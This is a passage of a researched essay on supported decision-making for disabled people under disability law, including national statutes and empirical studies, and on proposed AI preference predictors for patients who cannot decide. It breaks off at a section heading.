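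Telling others about the decision raises most of the legal questions, although it sounds like the simplest task. Ruth's landlord may address the supporter instead of her, and if he cannot follow her speech, he has to decide whether to believe the supporter's account of what she said. Guidance rarely addresses people in his position. Craigie and colleagues found that three of 40 documents were written for outsiders such as bank staff, and four for the people receiving support.

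Finally, for Ruth's decision to take effect, somebody has to pay the deposit, hire a van, notify the benefits office and arrange help in the evenings. Casey and colleagues cite a pilot programme in which families planned where their disabled relatives would live. The services needed for a relative to stay at home were often missing, so the relative had to move into residential care.

Only four of the 36 English documents advise asking the person what support they want, and only three warn that others may undermine the decision, for example by coercion. Of all 40 documents, 38 cite the Mental Capacity Act and four cite the Convention. Under the English act, supporters try to help the person meet the standard of the functional test, and if that fails, someone else may decide. Under the Convention, the supporter can supply the missing skill. If Ruth cannot work out whether she can afford the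 rent, an English assessor may conclude that she cannot weigh the decision. A supporter following the Convention would do the sums and tell her the answer, and the choice would remain hers. According to Craigie and colleagues, a parliamentary review of the act found that even the help it requires was "rare in practice".

### How the laws differ

Laws that provide for decision-making support differ mainly in who appoints the supporter, what the supporter may do, who can end the arrangement, and what happens if support isn't enough.

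| Design | Who appoints | What the supporter may do | Who can end it | What substitute remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia: representation agreement | The person | Help with decisions, or make them if the agreement allows | The person, by written notice | The representative, or a guardian appointed by a court |
| Sweden: personal ombud | The client accepts an ombud, with no court order | Advise and negotiate as the client asks, with no power to decide | The client | An administrator appointed by a court |
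| Peru: Legislative Decree 1384 (2018) | The person, or a judge if the person cannot express their will | Help with communication and understanding; represent the person only if authorised | The person, who also sets its length | A supporter appointed by a judge |
| Colombia: Law 1996 (2019) | The person, or a judge in limited cases | Much the same as in Peru | The person; an agreement lasts five years at most | A supporter assigned by a judge |
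| Ireland: 2015 Act | The person appoints an assistant or co-decision-maker | An assistant advises; a co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person | The person | A representative appointed by a court |
| United States: support agreement | The person | Gather and explain information and communicate decisions; in some states, enforce them | The person, often with formalities | A guardian appointed by a court |

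British Columbia adopted its Representation Agreement Act in 1996, ten years before the Convention. The Act lets a person whom the law would otherwise consider incapable of making a contract sign a valid representation agreement, which Kohn calls groundbreaking. It therefore avoids shutting out the many people who need support but would fail a capacity test for appointing supporters. But the person can also authorise the representative to make a wide range of decisions for them, so the Act makes substituted decisions easier too, although people often cite it as the model of supported decision-making.

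Sweden's personal ombuds work with people who have serious psychiatric disabilities. Municipalities, or organisations working for them, employ the ombuds, but the client decides what the ombud works on. An ombud could ring the housing office with Ruth and argue her case, but could not sign anything for her. Ombuds therefore have very little power to abuse. The scheme does not change the rest of the law, so Swedish courts can still appoint an administrator with authority over a person's affairs.

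The Irish Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into force in April 2023, has three levels. A decision-making assistant helps someone gather and understand information. A co-decision-maker makes specified decisions jointly with the person, who cannot validly make them alone while the agreement lasts. The co-decision-maker must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm is foreseeable, so Ruth would normally get her flat, but her supporter could veto a dangerous choice. If neither form of help is enough, a court can make the decision itself or appoint a decision-making representative. The Act still uses a functional test to move between these levels, so by the Committee's standard Ireland has reduced substituted decision-making but not ended it.

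Peru and Colombia went furthest by ending guardianship based on disability, Peru by decree in September 2018 and Colombia by law in 2019. Adults in both countries can choose a supporter and formalise the arrangement before a notary. If someone cannot express their will by any means, a judge can appoint a supporter and authorise that supporter to act for them. Whether this counts as substituted decision-making depends on how one treats people whose wishes are unclear. The reforms do remove the most common abuse of guardianship, in which a court overrules someone who is saying plainly what they want. Peru's civil code still allows guardians for spendthrifts and habitual drunkards, whether or not they have a disability.

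American states have mostly used private agreements. Texas passed the first statute recognizing them in 2015. Ten states and the District of Columbia had one by March 2021, and eighteen states and the District by late 2024. All of them still allow guardianship, though some states now forbid a court to appoint a guardian if support would meet the person's needs. In Delaware and Utah, a supporter can object to a finding that a patient lacks capacity to make medical decisions, and the doctors must then get a second opinion before anyone decides for the patient.

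### Whom the American statutes empower

Kohn examined the first wave of American statutes and concluded that most do more for supporters than for the people supported. Anyone may already ask a friend for advice, and a state that tried to prevent it would probably violate the constitutional freedoms of speech and association. Legislators in Delaware and Nevada nevertheless wrote that their acts "enable" supporters to assist. In most of the states, the only new right Kohn found for the disabled person was to have supporters keep the person's information confidential. Texas is an exception, because it makes supporters fiduciaries, who must act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest.

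A support agreement also has drawbacks for the person. In Alaska, someone who wants to end an agreement must do so before two witnesses or a notary and notify the supporter. In Indiana and Louisiana, they must end it in writing and give the supporter a copy. Someone who needs help writing might have to ask the supporter for help ending the agreement. North Dakota shields supporters from claims of ordinary negligence.

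Kohn's most serious complaint is that in Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, supporters can enforce a decision without involving the person who made it. Kohn imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps raising the subject until, after a quarrel, the person says they don't want to see the friend again. The supporter can then block the friend's number and turn him away at the door. The person would have made up with the friend in a week but never gets the chance. Ruth's supporter could do the same with the flat by waiting for a day when she is tired of the idea and then cancelling the tenancy, so that even though she meant what she said, she couldn't change her mind later.

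Outsiders have little reason to check whether a decision is really the person's own, because most of the statutes protect a bank or doctor who relies on an agreement in good faith, and in some states outsiders must rely on it. A supporter who invents a decision may therefore meet less resistance than a guardian would, since courts at least supervise guardians. One woman with an intellectual disability told Kohn she worried that if her state passed such a law, doctors would stop listening to her unless she brought a supporter.

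Defenders of the statutes reply that a right is of little use if others don't honour it. Ruth may be legally free to rent a flat, but a landlord who fears that a court will later cancel the lease will let the flat to someone else. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that a formal agreement gives doctors, bankers and lawyers the confidence to accept a disabled person's decision. This is a good argument for protecting a landlord who deals honestly with Ruth, but it does not justify letting her supporter act without her or making it hard for her to end the agreement.

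New York's 2022 law addresses part of the criticism. It requires a facilitator to review each formal agreement, and the state's office for developmental disabilities authorises the facilitator to work with the person and the supporters (Bailly, 2025, *Supported Decision-Making*). Outsiders get legal protection only if they accept decisions made under such an agreement. A facilitator can notice at the outset that a supporter is doing all the talking, but the review doesn't cover decisions made under the agreement, which may come years later. Bailly also quotes the state's main advocates of supported decision-making, who concede that they have not yet found effective ways to support some people with severe impairments, and that a much smaller need for guardianship remains.

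Kohn proposes separating support from legal status. States could encourage written agreements that give supporters no powers, let people authorise the release of their records to someone they trust, forbid guardianship where support is enough, and pay for support services. Manitoba already requires the government to provide support. Kohn thinks American legislators preferred agreements partly because they cost the state almost nothing and don't interfere with families. Her alternatives would cost more, but they would reach people who have nobody to sign an agreement with.

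### What researchers have measured

Kohn complains that advocates compare guardianship as courts practise it with an ideal form of support. Research on support in practice gives a more mixed picture. Casey and colleagues searched five databases for English-language studies of everyday decisions by adults with intellectual disabilities, published between 2006 and early 2022. They screened 4,915 papers and kept 81, which reported 76 studies. Sixty-nine were qualitative papers, seven were quantitative and five used both methods. Only 11 papers dealt explicitly with supported decision-making. The others looked at choice and control more broadly, for instance in group homes or self-advocacy groups.

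The people interviewed in these studies wanted to make decisions and wanted help with them. They valued supporters who knew them well, and disliked being underestimated or pushed. Paid staff consistently tried harder than relatives to be neutral, while relatives were more likely to think they knew what was best because they knew the person. But relatives were often the person's strongest advocates. An Irish survey from 2018 found that people living at home had more chances to make decisions than those in residential care.

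Several studies found that people who said they were supporting someone's decisions were making the decisions themselves. Parents and staff in one survey reported using supported decision-making for choices about contraception, but the disabled adult rarely had the final say. In a study of older people with intellectual disabilities, many said they had retired because their carers asked them to. Other cases are harder to judge. A Canadian support worker kept taking a reluctant client swimming because a doctor had advised it and the worker knew that this client resisted new things before coming to like them. The client did come to enjoy swimming, so the worker gave excellent support if the test is later satisfaction, but not if the test is whether the client's wish decided the matter at the time.

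Training seems to change how supporters talk about their role. The La Trobe framework, an Australian programme, teaches supporters to work through a decision in seven steps, from knowing the person to carrying out the decision. In interviews after the training, parents said they were more aware of their unconscious influence, used a more structured approach and involved more people. An earlier study had found parents controlling which decisions came up and guiding their children to the "right" answer. The later result is encouraging, but it relies on the parents' own accounts, and parents who have just been taught not to steer their children have a reason to say they have stopped.

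These studies measured satisfaction, confidence, attitudes, engagement and the number of chances to choose. Casey and colleagues describe no study that measured whether decisions came closer to what the person wanted. Such a study would be difficult but possible. An interviewer independent of the supporter could record what Ruth says she wants before the discussions begin, observe how the decision is made, and ask her some months later whether she regards it as her own. The study would also need a comparison group that received ordinary help, because people often change their minds for good reasons. Without a study like this, researchers cannot tell whether support helped a person decide or gently persuaded them.

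In a later review, *Decision making by people with intellectual disabilities*, Garcia Iriarte, Beltran Arreche and colleagues analysed 33 articles from 2000 to 2023 and reached similar conclusions about what helps. Trusted relationships, accessible information, chances to learn and supporters who believed the person could decide all made decisions easier. Garcia Iriarte and colleagues also found that disabled people internalise restrictions, which they class as a form of substituted decision-making. A resident who has heard for twenty years that she could not manage alone may never ask about moving to a flat, even if no court order or overbearing supporter prevents her. A study that counted only the decisions people express would miss this kind of restriction.

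### Pilots in South America

*Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) compares three projects that tried to build support networks from scratch. In each project, about half the participants had intellectual disabilities and the rest had psychosocial disabilities (those connected with mental health conditions).

The project in Bogotá ran from 2015 to 2016 with 23 adults. Each had five sessions of about two and a half hours to set out their goals and preferences in a personal booklet. Their families learnt how to support them. Interviewers and observers reported that some participants began to speak up and that families changed how they helped. The evaluation report did not cover decisions with legal consequences.

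In Lima, 20 adults took part between 2016 and 2018. Eight of the ten with intellectual disabilities made a personal plan. Participants in that group generally reported more autonomy, but they struggled to reach their goals because they lacked effective support. In the example of Ruth's move, this would mean completing the third task but struggling with the fifth. Participants with psychosocial disabilities came less regularly and valued meeting their peers, which they described as therapeutic. The organisers had hoped to recruit supporters from the wider community but largely failed.

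The third project ran in Mar del Plata, Argentina, from 2017 to 2019 and had 16 participants. Many of them discussed serious matters, including treatment, sexuality, property and living independently. The evaluators recommended a flexible set of tools that disabled people would help design.

Vásquez Encalada and colleagues say that the evaluations were too small to show which elements worked. None of the projects included people with higher support needs, for whom the dispute over Article 12 is sharpest. Vásquez Encalada's organisation helped run the project in Lima, although outsiders evaluated it. The Colombian and Peruvian projects began before those countries reformed their laws, so they cannot show what happens to people after guardianship ends.

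### Trials of crisis planning

The evidence is stronger in psychiatry, but for a narrower kind of support. In a joint crisis plan, a patient and the mental health team agree in advance, usually with an independent facilitator, what should happen if the patient becomes seriously ill again. The Committee regards planning ahead as an important form of support. Stavert (2021) points out in *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts* that the Committee also wants the person to decide when the plan takes effect, whereas most advance directives take effect when somebody finds that the person has lost mental capacity.

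Claire Henderson and colleagues published the first large randomised trial of crisis plans in 2004, with 160 patients in southern England. Over 15 months, 13 per cent of patients with a plan were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27 per cent of those without one. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues repeated the test in 2013 with 569 patients and found almost no difference: 18 per cent of those with a plan were compulsorily admitted, compared with 20 per cent of those without one. In 2022, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues published a French trial in which some of the 394 participants were offered help writing advance directives from trained peer workers who had experienced mental illness themselves. Within a year, 27 per cent of the group offered this help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 per cent of the comparison group.

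The different results may reflect how well staff carried out the plans, or who helped to write them. Compulsory admission is also an indirect measure of support. A fall in the rate means that doctors overruled fewer people, which matters a great deal under Article 12. But a patient might avoid compulsory admission because the plan got her the treatment she had asked for, or because she agreed to a plan her doctors preferred. The French study also used questionnaires on empowerment and recovery, and the group with peer workers scored higher on both. These questionnaires measure support more directly, although a patient can feel more in control without her own wishes deciding what happens.

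### What people with dementia and their families said

Sinclair and colleagues carried out 36 interviews in three Australian states with 25 people who had mild or moderate dementia and 32 relatives. Twenty-one of the people with dementia were interviewed with a spouse, parent or child. Most participants in both groups thought that a person with dementia should stay involved in decisions for as long as possible, though they did not always mean that the person should control the result. Sarah, who was 71, said she didn't mind if a decision went against her so long as others recognised that "you're still a person". Some people with dementia preferred to leave decisions to relatives they trusted. One, an 87-year-old woman, was relieved that her daughter had taken over many of her affairs, because she had worried about making mistakes.

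These views fit badly with a strict division between supported and substituted decisions, and some participants could not see the difference until the interviewers explained it. A woman who chooses to let her daughter make a decision is still exercising her agency. Another woman, Vera, wanted her guardians to follow "the real me, the undamaged me" if dementia changed how she talked. A supporter who simply obeyed the wishes she expressed after that change would be going against her request.

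Many participants were alarmed by the idea of a formal supporter because they assumed it meant a stranger, whereas relatives knew them and had earned their trust. When the interviewer asked about safeguards, a husband named Chris spoke of "a real bucket of worms". He could imagine a carer with "a mercenary viewpoint" arranging matters to suit himself. A woman called Ruby described a subtler pressure. If she didn't more or less do what her helpers suggested, they might tell her to do as she liked, "and then they leave". That possibility could affect what she says she wants even if her helpers never threaten or deceive her.

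The preference for relatives was particularly common when a relative sat in on the interview. Two men with dementia whom the researchers interviewed alone wanted outsiders involved. David had seen his sister's children take over her decisions for what he considered selfish reasons, and he wanted an impartial third party. Tony wanted qualified facilitators and expected families to object. Two interviews are weak evidence, but people may find it hard to ask for protection from their family when a relative is present. The researchers also had trouble recruiting people without close relatives, who have the most to gain from a public service such as Sweden's and the least from a private agreement.

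Sinclair and colleagues recommend a formal system in which professionals advise and oversee family supporters, and a representative can take over as a last resort, guided by the person's present and past wishes. They reject "total support", in which a supporter makes a decision that officially belongs to a person who can communicate no preference. They call it a "legal fiction" that may excuse supporters who have overstepped their role. The chair of the treaty negotiations raised the same case in 2006, when he asked whether 100 per cent support differed from substitution.

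## When a person's wishes are unclear, and whether a machine can interpret them

The Committee answers the chair's question in paragraph 21 of General Comment No. 1. If "significant efforts" have failed to establish what a person wants, the people around them must act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on the person's best interests. This means nobody may start interpreting while they could still find out from the person. The Committee does not specify how long people must try, or who decides that they have tried hard enough.

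According to De Sabbata, an interpreter can draw on the person's behaviour, earlier statements and circumstances, and should look for the choice closest to what the person would want. This resembles substituted judgment, but if someone has never been able to make such decisions, it is not obvious what they would have chosen. The Committee's standard is wider because an interpreter can also use what the person shows now.

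### An unconscious woman with no directive

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a married woman of 26, called S, whose heart stops. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later, her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, in which patients are sometimes awake but show no awareness. Tube feeding keeps her alive. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

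Significant efforts would have to include checking that S is unaware. Istace (2022), in *Empowering the voiceless*, cites research in which up to 40 per cent of patients diagnosed as vegetative showed signs of minimal consciousness. Some patients are aware but don't show it in their behaviour. In 2006 Owen and colleagues gave instructions to an apparently vegetative woman in a brain scanner, and her brain activity changed in response much as a healthy person's would. Monti and colleagues later used the same approach to get yes-or-no answers from one patient. Estimates of the share of such patients who respond in the scanner range from 10 to 17 per cent.

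Doctors do not yet use this method in ordinary care. It is slow and tiring for the patient, and it allows only a few questions, which somebody else has to choose. If S answered yes to "Are you in pain?", her doctors could act on it at once. A yes to "Do you want us to stop feeding you?" would be much harder to act on, because they could not easily tell whether she had understood the question, or whether she was severely depressed. Still, as the technology improves, the Committee's condition will become harder to meet, and families will have less excuse for interpreting a person's wishes without first trying to ask.

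If S gives no answer, her relatives have to rely on what they remember. Suppose her husband recalls her saying, after a visit to a nursing home, that she would hate to live like that, while her parents remember her praising a cousin who never gave up on a sick child. Under paragraph 21, the evidence that counts is evidence of S's own views, so her parents could not win by arguing that life is always worth preserving unless S thought so too. But the paragraph provides no way to choose between two sincere interpretations of her wishes. John Dawson, the legal scholar who proposed Fusion Law with George Szmukler, complains that the Committee underestimates how hard it can be to determine the wishes of someone who left no clear statement of them.

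### A man who communicates by gesture

Michael Bach, a Canadian disability researcher, begins with people who have profound intellectual disabilities, some of whom cannot give informed consent to an operation no matter how much support they receive. He supports universal legal capacity but criticises several of the usual defences of it. In a panel contribution reported in *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (Craigie, Bach and colleagues, 2019), he observes that nobody has made clear what "100% support" means. He thinks the claim that everyone would make their wishes known if given enough time "fails on a reality test". He also refuses to set these people aside as hard cases, because identifying them would require a test of their cognitive abilities, which the Committee rejects.

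Bach's proposal begins with a standard definition of autonomy by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in which people act autonomously if they act intentionally, with understanding, and free from controlling influences. Bach requires only the intention to come from the person, and argues that supporters who know them well can supply the understanding.

Daniel, for example, is a hypothetical man of 35 who does not speak and has a failing hip. Every morning he pulls his mother towards the door for a walk along the canal, and he pushes away anyone in a white coat. A surgeon offers to replace the hip. Daniel has no opinion about hip replacement, but his supporters can investigate what he values about his morning walk. He may love walking, the canal, or getting away from a noisy house. They could take him to the canal in a wheelchair one week and for a walk somewhere else the next.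 They could also ask the staff at his day centre what they have noticed, before his mother tells the staff what she thinks. If he is content only when he is on his feet, his supporters could reasonably ascribe to him an intention to keep walking. That intention would support the operation, even though he will probably push the anaesthetist away.

Bach and his co-author Lana Kerzner call this facilitated decision-making. As De Sabbata explains, it is the last of three levels, after decisions people make alone and decisions they make with assistance. It applies when attempts to communicate have failed and others must reconstruct what the person wants, usually from earlier declarations. Daniel has never made any, so others have to rely on his conduct instead. Bach wants safeguards to ensure that supporters act on sound interpretations.

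Critics would say that Daniel's mother and the surgeon have made this decision themselves and attributed it to him. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather argue that helping someone express their will can be hard to distinguish from diverting them from it, and that a system based on support therefore carries a higher risk of undue influence. Dawson adds that the Committee never explains when reconstructing a person's likely wishes stops being support and becomes substitution.

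Arlene Kanter, an American professor of disability law, concedes much of this. When someone cannot reason and has never been able to communicate, she accepts that another person has to make the decision "as a practical matter", based on what the person's will and preferences would be. She denies that the person should lose their legal capacity as a result. Bach would reply that Daniel's intention really is his own, and that all of us carry out plans with help from people who understand things we don't. A homeowner who wants a warm house leaves the boiler to an engineer. But Daniel's situation is different because he cannot dismiss his mother the way a homeowner can dismiss an engineer.

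A better reply is that interpretation limits what a supporter may do. A guardian acting on best interests could refuse the operation because surgery is risky, but Daniel's mother has to point to something about Daniel. How much this limits her depends on the evidence. There is plenty about walking, but if Daniel inherited a field, nothing in his behaviour would show whether he wanted to sell it, and anyone who claimed to be interpreting his will would be choosing for him on other grounds. A law could require supporters to record their evidence and to admit when they have none. When there is none, "100 per cent support" does seem to be substitution under another name. Whether the law should openly provide for it is part of the dispute about substitutes as a last resort.

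### A refusal that contradicts an earlier directive

Leila, an invented patient with bipolar disorder, has lost her savings and a job to earlier manic episodes. While she is well, she signs a directive. If she goes four nights without sleep and starts giving money away, her sister is to keep her bank card, and her doctors are to admit her to hospital and give her the drug that worked last time, even if she objects at the time. A year later, she meets both conditions. Leila says she has never felt better, tears up her copy of the directive and demands the card back.

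Szmukler distinguishes the two terms in the Convention's phrase "will and preferences". He uses "will" for a person's deeply held and fairly stable values, beliefs and commitments, and "preference" for what they are inclined to choose at the moment. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, Szmukler would generally give priority to the will. On this view, Leila's sister respects her by keeping the card.

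Paragraph 21 does not help the sister, because it applies only when people cannot determine what someone wants, and Leila is telling everyone what she wants. The Committee insists that states respect disabled people's decisions even in a crisis, but it also encourages people to plan ahead. Leila's current decision conflicts with the plan she made earlier, and the Committee protects both. Scholten and Gather argue that advance directives make little sense in a system that does not distinguish capacity from incapacity, because people write them while they have capacity so that others will follow them once they lose it.

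A defender of the Committee could answer that Leila chose the trigger herself. Nobody has to assess her mental capacity, because her sister only has to count the nights and look at the bank statements. Letting people define their own trigger has an advantage over a test imposed by law, and it leaves others less to judge. But her sister still has to judge whether an expensive birthday present counts as giving money away, and if Leila resists, someone may have to take her to hospital by force.

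Szmukler's distinction is also easy to abuse. A doctor who dislikes a refusal can call it a passing preference and claim to be serving the patient's deeper will. Even a sincere doctor may misjudge someone who has changed their mind, because a new commitment, such as a religious conversion, will look unstable at first. The case for overruling a refusal is about as strong as it could be for Leila. She wrote the instructions herself, from experience of the same situation, and in a few weeks she will be well enough to tell her sister whether it was right to follow them. Vera, the Australian woman who wanted her guardians to follow "the undamaged me", could not do this, because if dementia changed her wishes, she would not recover from it.

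### How preference predictors work

Interpreters of all three people have to infer wishes from incomplete evidence. Relatives often get this wrong, and many find the responsibility distressing, so some bioethicists have proposed help from a preference predictor, a statistical or AI model that estimates which treatment a particular patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007, and the formal proposal to an article that Annette Rid and David Wendler published in 2014. Their version would be a population model and would work as follows:

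1. Researchers survey a large, representative sample of people. Respondents give their age, gender, religion, education, state of health and general values, and say which treatments they would want in various imagined situations, such as six months in a vegetative state.
2. Statisticians calculate how strongly each characteristic is associated with each answer.
3. When a patient loses the ability to decide, a clinician enters the patient's characteristics.
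4. The model returns a probability. For S, it might be 70 per cent that someone like her would refuse further tube feeding.
5. The family and doctors consider this figure together with whatever else they know.

The model has no information about S beyond the groups she belongs to and whatever general facts the survey covered. If she differs from most young women of her background, it will probably be wrong about her. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the usual ethical objection that treatment should reflect the patient's own values, not broad correlations with race, age or social class. The correlations may also have troubling causes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained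 on those orders could wrongly predict that a patient wants to be resuscitated when the patient only distrusts hospitals.

In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, which they call the P4. Engineers would start with a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, which has learned general patterns of language from a vast amount of text. They would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection. For S, this might include her emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctor. Engineers could give some material more weight by using it more often in training, so that an answer about life support counted for more than her shopping history.

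While she was well, S could have answered a questionnaire about treatment, or played a game on her phone that made her trade one thing she valued against another, such as a longer life against an independent one. After her collapse, her husband and parents could add their own answers about her. Doctors would then use the model to predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

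As of 2024, nobody had built or tested this design. As evidence that it could work, Earp and colleagues cited models that predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, and one that convincingly imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They admitted that it was "no small leap" from films to decisions about life and death. The Dennett example also shows a difficulty, because a model can learn to write like S without learning what she would choose, particularly if she never wrote about illness.

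### How often predictions are right

A person who can no longer decide cannot confirm a prediction of their wishes. Researchers therefore ask people who can still decide what they would want in an imagined situation, have a relative or a model predict the answer, and count the matches. The accuracy usually reported for relatives and other human surrogates is about 68 per cent, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* takes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. On a yes-or-no question, 68 per cent is better than advocates of predictors sometimes imply by describing surrogates as little better than chance, although Earp and colleagues apply that description to cases in which it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated.

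*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first predictor based on machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested it on everyone. All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did, and the most accurate model was right 70.6 per cent of the time on average.

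Judging that figure requires knowing how many people wanted CPR. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that 65.2 per cent did, based on answers from 1,469 people aged 58 and over in the 2019–20 wave of the same Swiss survey. Starke and colleagues very probably used this wave too, because they compared their models with partners and, according to *I Wish I Knew*, another analysis of the survey, only that wave asked what people knew about their partners' wishes. The two samples are not identical, so the comparison is approximate.

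Take 100 patients, of whom 65 would want CPR and 35 would not. If doctors resuscitate everyone, they follow the wishes of 65. Relatives who are right 68 per cent of the time get 68 patients right, and a model with the Swiss accuracy gets about 71. So the model is right about three more patients than the relatives and six more than doctors who ask nobody. The total also hides which mistakes it makes. Both models in this table are right about 71 patients:

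| Policy | Wishes followed | Resuscitated against their wishes | Left to die although they wanted CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitate everyone | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Model A, which rarely predicts refusal | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Model B, which predicts refusal more often | 71 | 14 | 15 |

Most people would regard wrongly withholding CPR as worse than wrongly giving it, because a patient who survives unwanted CPR can refuse it next time. Others fear long dependence more than death. Anyone using a model to interpret a patient's wishes has to decide how to weigh these two mistakes, and the model's accuracy alone can't settle that.

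A person's wishes may rest on a misunderstanding. A 70-year-old in Switzerland who receives CPR outside hospital has a less than 8 per cent chance of surviving to leave hospital. When Swiss survey respondents were asked to choose this chance from four broad ranges, only 9.3 per cent chose correctly. Meier and colleagues found that these respondents were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR for themselves, after allowing for health, education and other differences. In earlier experiments, most patients declined CPR once someone had explained the odds. A machine that perfectly predicted the Swiss answers would therefore reproduce many choices that people might abandon after a short conversation with a doctor.

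People also change their minds for other reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. A model trained on what S wrote at 22 may be out of date when she is 26, and so may her mother's memories.

It remains uncertain how much personal data would improve the predictions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) expect a model fine-tuned on the individual to do better than the Swiss models, possibly by a wide margin. Yet one of the Swiss models already used richer personal information, and none exceeded 70.6 per cent. Earp and colleagues also cite a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model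 simulate them. The model matched participants' answers to a long social survey about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that "something like 85% accuracy" would far exceed that of most surrogates. But the study's 85 per cent is relative to how consistently participants answered. If they repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the model would have got 68 per cent of all answers right. The survey was also mostly about social attitudes, not treatment.

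*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives further reason for caution. The researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a donated kidney, and asked them to predict the person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A simple neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 76 to 82 per cent of the time, so the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models did not use it well. Choosing between strangers is different from choosing one's own treatment, and the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models on them. Even so, the result suggests that a short, well-designed questionnaire and a modest statistical model might serve S better than a chatbot trained on all her emails.

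### Whether a prediction can authorise treatment

Consent is something a person does, and S has not done it, even if someone correctly predicts that S would agree. If a neighbour correctly predicts that you would sell him your car for £3,000, he is still not entitled to leave the money and drive the car away. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a related warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, an Italian society of anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors, that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as expressed wishes. S may have joked to a friend about pulling the plug without expecting a hospital to treat the joke as an instruction.

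Defenders of predictors can accept this, because a relative's guess is not S's consent either. Earp and colleagues want human surrogates to keep whatever legal authority they have and to use the model only as evidence. They also want people to decide in advance whether anyone may build such a model of them, what it may learn from, and how much weight it should have against their family's opinion. If S had done this, she would have authorised the method, though not the particular answer. For patients who never gave permission, Earp and colleagues listed four options in 2024 but declined to choose among them: ask the relatives, use only public information, go ahead without permission, or don't build the model.

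Patients' permission for the method matters because people care how others decide for them. The philosopher Jakob Thrane Mainz has criticised the original predictor on these grounds, pointing out that some patients would object to any prediction based on their demographic group. A patient might also object to a model that had read her private messages. But fewer people insist on having their family decide than one might expect. In a study that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want.

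Keeping the model advisory may be harder than it sounds. Their article drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics* alone, and several critics feared that a numerical prediction would put pressure on grieving relatives. S's husband might feel that he had to disprove the model before anyone would listen to him. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues answer that families can decline to use it, and that relatives and doctors already have to justify their views to each other. They concede that even an optional tool could make families feel obliged to use it, and propose small, controlled trials to measure this pressure before any wider use. Rid and Wendler, who proposed the population model, co-wrote the reply, so it presents the inventors' own case for predictors.

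The objection about authorisation has less force against another use, suggested by Ballantyne and Style, in which a predictor drafts an advance directive while the person is still well. S would read the draft, correct its mistakes and sign it. Her signature would supply the authority that a prediction lacks, and her corrections would show how accurate the model had been. This use would also partly answer the philosopher Heidi Mertes, who asks why anyone should use AI when they could ask people to write directives themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals have spent decades asking, with little success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning made treatment more likely to match patients' goals. The review's finding should concern them as well, since a directive drafted by AI could also go unread.

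### Whether a model needs the person's reasons

Some critics hold that respecting a patient requires more than predicting her choice correctly. Stephen John, a philosopher, argued against the original predictor that decisions for a formerly autonomous person should rest only on reasons and evidence that the person would have taken into account. S might refuse tube feeding because she values independence, but she is unlikely to refuse it because she is a woman of 26. Starke and Jox, who worked on the Swiss predictor, have criticised the personalised version because a language model cannot understand the reasoning behind a patient's preferences as well as someone who has shared her life. They also suspect that a fine-tuned model might drift back towards the most common opinion in its original training data. It would then give the wrong answer for patients with unusual views, the people Earp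 and colleagues designed it to help.

Earp and colleagues reply that this is a double standard. If a grandfather has told his family he doesn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, they can respect his wish without knowing his reasons. Earp and colleagues treat the drift towards common opinion as a technical problem that experiments will have to settle. They add that a model could supply reasons for people to examine. One such reason might be that in June 1990 a man named John wrote to a friend, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

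The reply works for the grandfather because he stated his wish. When nobody stated anything, the family needs grounds for believing one interpretation over another, and a probability alone gives them none that they can discuss. John's email is much more useful because his relatives can check that he wrote it, read what came before and after, and ask whether he still thought so twenty years later. But the evidence is then the email, and the model has only helped to find it. A language model's stated reason may also have little to do with how it arrived at its prediction. A system that found the ten most relevant things S had written, including any that conflicted, might therefore help her husband and parents more than one that gave a 70 per cent probability that she would refuse. It would also fit paragraph 21 better, since the best interpretation has to be of S's own will and preferences.

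### Predicting a choice or a deeper value

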